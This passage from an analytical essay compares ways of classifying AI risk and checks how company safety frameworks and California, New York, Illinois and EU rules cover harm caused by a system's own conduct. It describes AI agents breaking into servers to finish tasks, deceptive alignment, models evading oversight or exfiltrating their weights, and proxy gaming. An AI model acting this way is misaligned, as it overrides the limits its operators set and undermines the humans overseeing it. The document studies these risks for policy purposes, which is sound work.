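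Unlike the vans, the strategists might respond to attempts to undo the damage. If a government taxed their activities, they might look for a loophole, because the tax would take resources away from the businesses they serve. They might be very good at finding one, so a policy that would work on vans for a century might stop working on the strategists once they had studied it.

The outcome needed both Bob's choice and the system's aims, so changing either could have prevented it. A legislature could have stopped Bob from buying the strategist, or its makers could have given it better aims. That several labels fit is therefore no great problem, because people can apply the remedies for each, as Shah and colleagues recommend for mixed cases. A regulator who had only the classes of misuse and accident, and who decided that Bob did not intend the outcome, would call it an accident and look for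 a fault in the product. For many years she would find none, because Bob's business would be thriving as the makers had promised.

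## Categories added for structural risk and misalignment

Writers on AI risk have responded to difficulties like Bob's case mainly by adding two categories, structural risk and misalignment. Many lists now include both, but only misalignment, which concerns a system's own objectives, has much to do with whether AI is passive. A regulator could add structural risk to her list and still treat every AI system as a passive artifact.

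### The last step before the harm

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective to the categories of misuse and accident. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on that step too, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and someone could have intervened earlier.

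Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, tightly interlocking railway schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to mobilise completely if they did, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If they did matter, they contributed to the war while working as intended and without anyone misusing them.

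Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the Uber crash of 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. The software did fail to identify the woman, but later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

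Social scientists distinguish agency, what particular people do, from structure, the environment and incentives in which they do it. Changing a malicious person's motives or access can reduce misuse, and making an engineer more careful can reduce accidents. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour could make harm much less likely. A structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would barely affect the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

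Suppose 100 hikers cross a slope and each has a 5% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

If one hiker stays at home, the exponent falls to 99 and the answer is still about 0.994. If the park moves the path to a gentler slope, where each hiker has a 0.1% chance, the answer falls to about 0.095.

Snow, brakes and railways are all passive, so an objection that applies equally well to railways can't show that the two-way division fails because AI has aims of its own. At most, it shows that the division was already too narrow for older technologies such as steam engines. The agents in this account are people, namely the malicious user and the careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. That definition classes the AI agent's break-in with the car crash, and the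 structural perspective doesn't change this.

### A perspective or a class

Many people who adopted the term "structural risk" used it to name a third class of risk, alongside misuse and accidents. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that it is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, by asking how incentives lead even competent and well-meaning people to do harmful things. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it also involved some incompetence. If researchers publish a language model to improve their reputations and a propagandist then uses it to produce misinformation, that is misuse with a structural cause.

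On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger's belief that most of it is structural would need rephrasing, perhaps as the still substantial claim that changing incentives would reduce the risk more than stopping bad actors or fixing bugs would. Clarke and Whittlestone also allow people to define a class of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they say they are doing so and accept that its boundaries will be vague. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* similarly treats accidents and misuse as the last steps in longer causal chains, and sorts what leads to them into structural causes, causes in the AI system, and feedback loops.

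One commenter objected that even Clarke and Whittlestone accepted the word "accident" too readily. The commenter argued that the Uber engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe, so they had made a decision. Clarke replied that he had not meant to call it simply an accident, and that he had come to find the categories more confusing than helpful. He wrote that things go wrong through "malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and often a complicated mixture of all three.

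This is good advice for investigating a bridge or a bank. For the break-in, an investigator who followed it would ask whether the firm's staff were malicious or incompetent and what pressure they were under. She could answer all of these questions correctly without learning that the agent was trying to get a file.

### Whether structural risk has room for a system's objective

The counterfactual test seems at first to exclude the break-in from structural risk, even if competition had made the firm hurry, because the break-in would not have happened if that one agent had behaved differently.

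The Hugging Face intrusion is less straightforward. Hundreds of agents took part, and stopping any one of them would probably have made little difference, as with the hikers. But they ran on very few models, so a developer could have changed the behaviour of many agents at once by changing one model. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a harm as structural only if nobody could have prevented it just by getting a single person to act differently, or by improving the alignment or safety controls of a single system. They also count AI systems, along with people and organisations, among the parties whose interactions can cause structural harm.

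*TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's taxonomy of society-scale harms, includes a story that shows how systems' objectives could matter in such interactions. Companies adopt software that helps managers, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that keep human workers can't match the prices of firms that don't. In time, a group of automated companies, which Critch and Russell call a production web, supplies itself with everything it needs. Each company's software has learned from imitating business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people can't easily stop this because they depend on the companies for basic needs.

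This is a more detailed version of the fifth case, in which companies hand one decision after another to AI agents. No single company is to blame, so the harm is structural. But the companies' systems are not passive, because they use up water to produce things. Clarke and Whittlestone likewise count some scenarios of failed alignment as structural. In these scenarios, competition leads capable people with no bad intentions to hand over control gradually.

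Critch and Russell also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. Programs with fixed selling rules could cause a crash like that even if none of them had an objective that the crash served. Structural risk can therefore involve a system's objectives but doesn't require any, so calling a harm structural leaves open whether the systems involved were passive.

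The same is true of loss of control. As Bengio and colleagues define it in their 2026 report, it does not require that the AI systems have *gained* control. People trying to recover control would want to know whether the systems had gained it, since a passive system would not resist them.

### Naming the system as a source of harm

In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* listed the system itself among the causes of danger, under the heading "independently". Yampolskiy would probably have classed the agent's break-in as a mistake, though it seems to fit this heading. The heading covers modifications that a system makes to itself, as when an AI improves itself until it throws off the rules its makers built in. He puts misaligned goals under "by mistake", along with ordinary bugs and misheard commands. His examples include an AI that kills people to protect itself,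 and a system built only to answer questions that tries to get more computing power "at any cost".

Yampolskiy's classification makes sense for his question of how a system *became* dangerous. A designer can give a system the wrong goal by mistake, and the system can pursue it without error. Yampolskiy was more worried about people who build dangerous systems on purpose, because they can include every other kind of danger in the design.

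*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) adapted this scheme and kept only two causes, "on purpose" and "by mistake". It distinguished two types of AI and covered only the first because the second was "non-existent". Its version of the two-way division is unusual in resting openly on a belief about which AI systems exist. Navigation programs already had objectives in the modest sense used here, so the belief was not that all existing AI was passive, and the missing type must have involved something more. Anyone who copied the two columns without the explanation would have unknowingly adopted the belief.

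*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) labels four sources of risk much as Yampolskiy does. Malicious use is intentional, the competitive race to build AI is environmental or structural, failures in organisations are accidental, and rogue AIs are "internal". The rogue AI category includes proxy gaming, in which a system optimises a flawed objective to an extreme degree. Yampolskiy calls a wrong goal a mistake because he classifies the danger by how the system got the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues call it an internal cause because they classify the danger by what the system then does with the goal, so they can agree with him about what happened and still label it differently.

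The version in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is more useful for choosing a remedy. The paper recommends audits, several layers of defence and a better safety culture for organisational accidents such as Chernobyl, and technical research on keeping systems under control for rogue AIs. It also classes the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, so a system can be rogue because someone intended it to be.

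Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, classify catastrophes by whether they involve the agency of a human, an AI, both together, many interacting agents, or nobody. They think this shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Within human agency, they distinguish error, terror and "rational" risk-taking, as when company owners put profit before safety. Bob would fit this last class better than misuse.

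Turchin and Denkenberger treat AI agency as developing gradually. When a system has little agency, faults in how people programmed its goals may count as human error. A system with full agency, which includes a model of itself and goals it pursues for their own sake, may count as an autonomous agent. The agent in the fourth case would probably fall short of this standard, because it sought the file only to complete a task somebody had given it. Turchin and Denkenberger's table of catastrophes has no entry under "non-aligned AI" for systems below human level, but they were listing ways civilisation might end, so they had no reason to include an incident like the fourth case.

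Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss the Uber crash, but draw nearly the opposite lesson from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They accept that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, including poor regulation and shortsighted management, but they think most accidents have a main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. Here they think it clear that the AI should become better at recognising pedestrians. If the engineers did switch off the emergency brake to make the car look better, that improvement might not have been enough to prevent the crash. Neither account requires the car to have an objective, so they disagree only about how far back in the causal chain to look.

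### Separating who caused the harm from whether it was intended

A classification can also separate cause from intention, as Slattery and colleagues do in their repository of risks from earlier frameworks. They could code about 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. The earlier frameworks attribute 42% of these to AI systems, 38% to humans, and 20% to an interaction or no clear source. They describe 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and leave the intention unclear in 30%. The next table combines cause and intention.

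| Presented as caused by | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23% | 9% |
| AI systems | 8% | 20% |

These figures are sums of the published shares for harm before deployment, after deployment and at other times. Slattery and colleagues don't print shares below 2%, so the true figure for intentional harm by AI could be nearly 10%. The rest of the risks, about 40%, had no clear answer to at least one of the questions.

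The two-way division would call the top left cell misuse and the other three accidents. Intentional harm by AI systems would then make up between a fifth and a quarter of the accidents. This share reflects what writers on AI have worried about, not how often such harm occurs. Still, it suggests that systems with their own aims are a sizeable part of what "accident" has to cover.

The 8% is a mixed group, however, because Slattery and colleagues' definition of "intentional" doesn't specify whose goal leads to the harm. One of their examples is an AI programmed to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. They also sort the same risks by subject, and that list is clearer because it has one entry for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values and another for AI that lacks capability or robustness. They have not yet tested whether independent users would classify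 new risks the same way.

Their third question is when the harm occurs. They count a product as deployed once end users are using it. The Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so it would seem to count as intentional harm by AI before deployment. Less than 2% of the risks they coded, from frameworks collected up to the end of 2025, fit that combination.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, uses the same three questions but allows only two answers to each, so every incident falls into exactly one of eight types. It keeps the old split between intentional and unintentional harm, and applies it to AI systems as well as people. But because there is no "other" option, whoever classifies the GTG-1002 espionage campaign has to decide whether a human or an AI caused it, when Claude did most of the work and people chose the targets.

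### Harm compared with what the creators expected

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They build their taxonomy like an engineer's fault tree, in which the branches at each point cover every possibility. They concede that covering every possibility doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover them all.

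The first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating, and it includes the production web. The other five types depend on what the technology's creators intended. The effects may be bigger than the creators expected, as when a company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters and the text leaks onto the internet. The effects may also be worse than expected, or the creators may be indifferent to them. In the last two types, criminals or states turn the technology into a weapon.

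The type for indifference addresses Krueger's complaint about known side effects. In Critch and Russell's example, a company's automated testing learns to attract users by causing problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable and changing it never seems convenient. Nobody at the company intends to hurt users, but the harm is foreseeable.

Critch and Russell put harm that serves a system's objective mostly under "worse than expected". In another of their stories, an email assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes people nervous, so it learns to advise them to keep secrets, and after some years a large part of the population is anxious and easily offended. There they also explain why a system might deceive its user or prevent the user from turning it off. They plainly don't think of such systems as passive, but they classify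 the harm by whether the outcome disappoints the system's creators, much as the 2016 definitions of an accident do. They criticise Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share a single intention, and they add a type for cases where there is no such intention. Even with this addition, the system's own aims don't determine the type.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouping together pathways to harm that similar measures could address. The list resembles the two-way division with additions, though they arrived at it differently. They also name what drives each kind of risk. For misuse it is "The user is an adversary", and for misalignment it is "The AI is an adversary". They attribute mistakes to the complexity of the real world, and structural risks to incentives and culture.

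This splits the old class of accidents at the point the remedy claim requires. A developer then needs a way to recognise an AI adversary, and the broad sense of "knowingly" supplies one. Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misaligned if the system produced it for an *intrinsic reason* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could train a small program to detect the reason in the system's internal activity, even if the system cannot put it into words.

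An AI can make a mistake for an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in its surroundings. For example, it might make a joke about death that would usually be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral. An AI system also made a mistake when it took a sarcastic comment seriously and advised adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

The misalignment category includes very different systems. A program that rejects loan applications from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, because part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's group. An assistant that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses is also misaligned. The most extreme case is deceptive alignment, the risk that most concerns Shah and colleagues, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it.

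The loan program is unlike a typical adversary. Rejecting the applicants need not serve any objective it has, and if the bank removed the information it relied on, the program would not start using a substitute unless someone retrained it. It may be as passive with respect to the harm as a badly calibrated scale. Misalignment in this scheme is therefore considerably broader than harm that serves a system's objective.

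Shah and colleagues define misalignment this broadly because they hope to rule it out through informed oversight, in which the overseers know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and judge the output correctly in that light. This could expose a hidden bias as well as a hidden plan. It could not help with a system that designed a new chemical compound without any information about its destructive properties, because the overseers would have nothing to find. Shah and colleagues class that case as a mistake.

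The line is hard to draw for the self-driving car. Suppose it overlooks people crossing outside a crosswalk because its training included few of them. One could call this a lack of information, and therefore a mistake. But the cause is a pattern the system learned in training, as with the loan program, and researchers might be able to detect that pattern in the system. Shah and colleagues' general description of mistakes favours calling this a mistake, but their definition of an intrinsic reason also allows the other classification.

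Shah and colleagues also argue that misalignment is a property of the system, so examining the model is enough to assess it for particular inputs, whereas the other areas require looking at how people use the system. OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face intrusion somewhat weakens this argument. The model's instructions and surrounding software affected its behaviour so much that a developer who examined it with one set of inputs might learn little about how it would behave with another. Shah and colleagues do acknowledge that a system may have worse goals in some contexts than in others.

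The paper defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough for people to have time, in principle, to act. Mistakes, by contrast, result from a short series of outputs. The paper mostly sets aside structural risks because they often require new norms or institutions, and mistakes in the expectation that safety engineering will handle them. It therefore offers little help to a government worried about handing decisions over to AI agents.

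Shah and colleagues state that "this is not a categorization", so it would be unfair to criticize the scheme for its unclear boundaries. A developer can combine measures from several areas without deciding whether the car's error counts as a mistake, but someone entering the crash in a database must decide.

### The five cases under five schemes

The table below applies five of these schemes to the five cases from the beginning. Critch and Russell, and Hendrycks and colleagues, were writing about much larger disasters, so the entries for their schemes show where each kind of harm would go if it were large enough.

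| Case | Yampolskiy | Slattery and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | On purpose | Human, intentional | Malicious use | Criminal weapon | Misuse |
| Car crash | By mistake | AI, unintentional | Organisational risk | Worse than expected | Mistake |
| Robot that covers the mess | By mistake | AI, intention depends on whose goal counts | Rogue AI | Worse than expected | Misalignment |
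| Agent's break-in | By mistake | AI, intentional | Rogue AI | Worse than expected | Misalignment |
| Handover of decisions | No clear place | Human or other, unintentional | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility | Structural risk |

The schemes classify the fraud the same way, and the two-way division already handled it well. Four of them also have a suitable category for the handover. Yampolskiy's does not, because he was explaining how a particular system becomes dangerous, and in the handover every system may be doing what its firm wants.

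The schemes differ most on whether the break-in belongs with the car crash. Yampolskiy's scheme and Critch and Russell's both have more than two classes, but they still group these cases together, as the two-way division does. The other three schemes separate them. Adding classes therefore doesn't by itself remove the problem with "accident". A scheme has to account for what the system was doing, and one based only on the creators can miss this even with six types.

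This distinction hardly matters when the question is who should answer for a harm, as it is for Critch and Russell, because in both cases that is probably the firm that built or ran the system. It matters more to an engineer who has to prevent the next harm.

The robot is hard to classify for a different reason. Under Slattery and colleagues' scheme, a coder who considers the designer's goal will call the covered mess unintentional, because the designer expected a clean office, but a coder who considers the robot's reward will call it intentional. The break-in is similarly hard to classify under Shah and colleagues' scheme. If the agent could not have known that the server belonged to somebody else, the harm might be a mistake, even though the agent went after the file as deliberately as if it had known.

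The schemes that separate the break-in from the crash also require more evidence. Applying them means finding out what the system was pursuing or what it knew, whereas the two-way division requires only finding out whether a person wanted the harm, which is often easy. METR's investigators could not be sure why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though they had the agents' own written reasoning.

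## Effects of the taxonomy on policy and company rules

Between 2023 and 2026, the largest AI companies wrote safety rules for their own models, and several governments wrote rules for the companies. If dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents led the people writing them to think of AI systems as passive, these rules should contain a lot about criminals and terrorists and very little about what a system might do without being asked.

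Reading a policy or company rule is enough to check which risks it concentrates on, but explaining why is harder. A rule may concentrate on bioterrorism because its authors had only misuse and accident in mind, or because they had spent their careers on bioterrorism.

### Company thresholds

The companies' frameworks rely mainly on thresholds. A company tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic published the earliest of the three main frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It traced catastrophic risk to deliberate misuse and to models that act autonomously against their designers' intentions. Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had led the 2016 paper that defined accidents by what the designer had in mind.

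OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The first version of each set a threshold for autonomy. Google DeepMind's threshold applied to a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

| Version | Mainly about human misuse | Mainly about the system's own conduct |
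|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Help with catastrophic misuse | Early signs of autonomy |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion | Autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological weapons, hacking | Autonomy |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction | A checkpoint for autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking | Ability to evade basic oversight |
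| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking | Four topics for further research |

The table leaves out automated AI research, which all three companies came to track. It fits either column, since a reckless person or a system with bad aims could exploit it.

The prediction therefore fails for the first versions, since all three covered the system's own conduct. But these thresholds concern what a model *can* do. A model that copies itself to a rented server when a tester tells it to has that ability, even if it would never do so unasked. The misuse thresholds also concern ability. Breaking into a server takes the same skill whether a thief directs the agent to do it or the agent does it on its own to finish an innocent task, so a test of hacking ability gives warning of both.

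The two kinds of risk require different safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against malicious users, such as vetting who gets access, separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, such as overseeing what it does. A company with only the first set would be badly prepared for a misaligned model.

Two of the companies later relaxed their thresholds for autonomy. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a threshold for self-replication with a checkpoint that requires more testing but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved several risks, including autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards, to a list of research topics. The same list included nuclear and radiological weapons, which need a human to use them, so the move is weak evidence of a return to treating AI as a tool. OpenAI's criteria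 for keeping a risk in the main group included that the risk be plausible and measurable, and neither criterion depends on whose aim causes the harm.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold to its safety framework in February 2025 for models that understand their situation and can get round basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large deployments inside the company. Reviewing internal deployments matters because an agent can cause harm as soon as its developer switches it on, whereas a criminal outside the company can usually misuse a model only after it is released or stolen.

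The clearest link between a classification and a company's rules also comes from Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues, who separate misuse from misalignment, write that the company puts its strategy for misuse into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework. By then the framework also had a threshold for models evading oversight, which is a misalignment risk, so they were describing its main use, not its only one. Still, the way the company divides the work matches the classification.

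A company can check its defences against misuse by having staff try to misuse the model without causing actual harm. Because a real criminal might put in more effort, the company gives these testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. If the testers still can't get dangerous help, that is some evidence that a criminal couldn't either. But a tester can imitate a poisoner more easily than she can imitate the model, because she doesn't know what the model would do if it thought nobody was looking.

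The companies first acted on their thresholds in 2025, because of the risk that their models could help people make biological weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. Safeguards against malicious users were therefore among the first to take effect under the frameworks, although the frameworks had covered autonomous systems from the beginning.

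### Bletchley and the renamed institute

Governments also named both kinds of risk early. Before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration that refers to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

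"Unintended" is the usual word for an accident, but the rest of the phrase describes an unusual one, because alignment with human intent is not a concern for a passive machine such as a brake. The signatories evidently had more than passive machines in mind, even though they kept the contrast between what people intend and what they don't.

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these risks involve a human culprit. The government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. An engineer who uses "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks would read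 the new name as a move from one to the other.

The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. Kyle said at the time that the work would stay the same. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it has since reported on agents that took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. Someone who judged British policy by the announcement alone would overestimate how far it had shifted towards misuse.

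The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A biased loan program is about as passive as AI gets, and the harm it does is often unintended. Bias would therefore have been an obvious topic to keep if officials had been thinking of AI as passive tools that people either misuse or have accidents with. Its exclusion suggests that they chose topics by some other criterion, probably whether a security ministry deals with them.

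The line between misuse and accident still has consequences. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom the public and politicians treat as experts, and that these effects grow stronger once the boundaries are built into journals, funding bodies and departments. Their argument is about AI safety as a whole, with bias and privacy as the topics at risk of neglect, and they don't test it on misuse and accident. But if it also applies to that distinction, the classification could influence policy without anyone believing anything false about machines. For example, an institute's criminal misuse team will hire people who know about crime and ask for a budget to study it.

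### Conduct that no human supervised

The American state laws deal with a system's own conduct quite directly. California's SB 53, in the copy that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

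- It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Only the first of these normally requires a malicious person. The second excludes attacks that people meaningfully supervise, so it might not cover a campaign like GTG-1002, whose operators approved the main steps, but could cover the same attack by an unsupervised agent. Legislators who could imagine harm only as misuse or breakdown would probably have done the opposite.

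California therefore judges a model's conduct as if a human had done it, but only for the four traditional crimes. A cyberattack counts whether or not it would be a crime if a human had done it. The act doesn't define "cyberattack", so whether the agent's break-in is one depends on the ordinary meaning of the word.

The act doesn't settle how to judge intent for the four crimes. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's electricity cuts the power to a ward and patients die. This would be murder if a human had done it in order to kill them, but not if he had misread a label. So a court that puts a human in the agent's place must also decide what that human had in mind. It could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results, as Ayres and Balkin recommend, or it could look in the agent's records for signs that the deaths served one of its objectives. Under the second approach,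 those objectives would help determine whether the act applied.

SB 53 also defines an AI model as a system that generates outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective can be a goal that nobody wrote down, such as one a system picked up in training. The law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. There would have been little reason for a law aimed only at misuse by customers to cover a company's own use of models before release.

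New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definitions. The amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) both repeat the clause about human crimes almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker had signed the Illinois act by 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Because New York and Illinois copied existing text, the three acts provide little more evidence about how legislators think than one act would.

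### New York's first version

According to the copy in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined AI as a system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this definition does not cover objectives that a system acquires in training without anyone choosing them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had removed "human-defined" from its definition of AI in 2023.

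The same act nevertheless had the most demanding rule about autonomous behaviour of any of these statutes. Developers had to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, and the first kind listed was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". They had to report an incident even if it hurt nobody, as long as it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

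The act's version of the clause about human crimes was also broader, covering any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or abetting such a crime. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The act had no matching provision for harm that the model inflicted by itself, so a developer could not cite the model's own conduct as an intervening cause.

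The definition that came closest to presupposing passive artifacts was in the same law as the strictest requirement to report what models do without being asked. In a single amendment, the legislature later corrected the definition and dropped the reporting requirement. If wording about the nature of AI had driven the substance of the law, the definition and the requirement should have changed in the same direction.

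### Whether anyone would have to report the break-in

In the fourth of the original cases, an agent breaks into another company's server to get a useful file. This case is a fair test of these rules because it is serious but far from catastrophic. Suppose the agent runs on a frontier model, nobody is hurt, and the victim spends a few hundred thousand dollars on repairs.

In the European Union, the developer would have to consult two texts. *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 2 August 2025, requires companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, among other duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives deadlines and details. The code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act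 website, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the law.

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Is the break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | 72 hours | Probably, if it showed a greater risk of critical harm |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Probably not |
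| EU definition of a serious incident | Without undue delay | Only if it led to one of the listed harms |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Yes, if the breach was serious |

California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and repair costs of this size are far too small to qualify. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

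The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision depends on what the model was trying to do, so it would make no sense for a passive artifact. But it protects only the developer's controls, and the agent in the fourth case got around someone else's. The provision might have applied if the agent had also disguised its traffic to fool its developer's monitoring. Tests designed to elicit such deception are exempt, but it is arguable whether that exemption covers tests like OpenAI's in July, where the company had asked for hacking but not for escape.

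The user had asked for an ordinary task and the agent had done something else, so under New York's first version the main question would have been whether the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm. The developer could argue that taking one file is weak evidence about the risk of a billion-dollar disaster. A regulator could answer that an agent willing to get round a lock for one file may do it for something bigger. Both arguments would be about the agent's behaviour, which is where the useful information is.

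European law defines a serious incident by its results. According to a summary of draft guidance on high-risk AI systems by the law firm Freshfields, it is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, the first of which is death or serious harm to health. The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty. The academic paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that legislators treated an incident as a risk that has already materialised, although the act generally aims to manage risks before that happens. The paper also finds it unclear how a definition written for AI systems applies to general-purpose models.

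If incidents are defined by their results, it doesn't matter whose aim caused them, so nobody has to choose between misuse and accident before filing a report. The bank fraud, the car crash and the break-in are all reportable if they do enough harm of a kind the definition covers. The European Commission's *Recital 115* likewise refers to incidents that "the development or use of the model" causes, without distinguishing good use from bad.

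The code is more specific. It requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if its model was directly or indirectly involved. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, meaning their removal from secure storage by a model or an intruder. A developer must also report if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. So the developer would probably have to report the break-in even if it had only sold the model to the firm that ran the agent.

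The code's glossary defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, together with accidental leaks of a model. This keeps the old contrast between hostile and accidental, but an AI model can now be on the hostile side. In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues had classed every malicious fault as human-made. Including AI took only a few extra words, which suggests that the contrast itself never prevented an AI model from being classed as hostile.

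Developers must also supply a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. For the break-in, the developer would have to explain how the agent got past the lock. Developers can leave the analysis out of the first report, but they must submit the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission issued a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

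Signatories to the code must always assess four risks before any incident occurs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because loss of control is listed separately, a developer can't satisfy the code by studying only malicious users.

### Other reasons for the attention to misuse

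All of these texts address a system's own conduct, but misuse has received more emphasis. All three states' definitions list weapons first, the first safeguards that companies activated under their thresholds were against misuse, and the British government advertised its institute mainly as a defence against criminals. The taxonomy might be the cause of this emphasis, but so might several other things.

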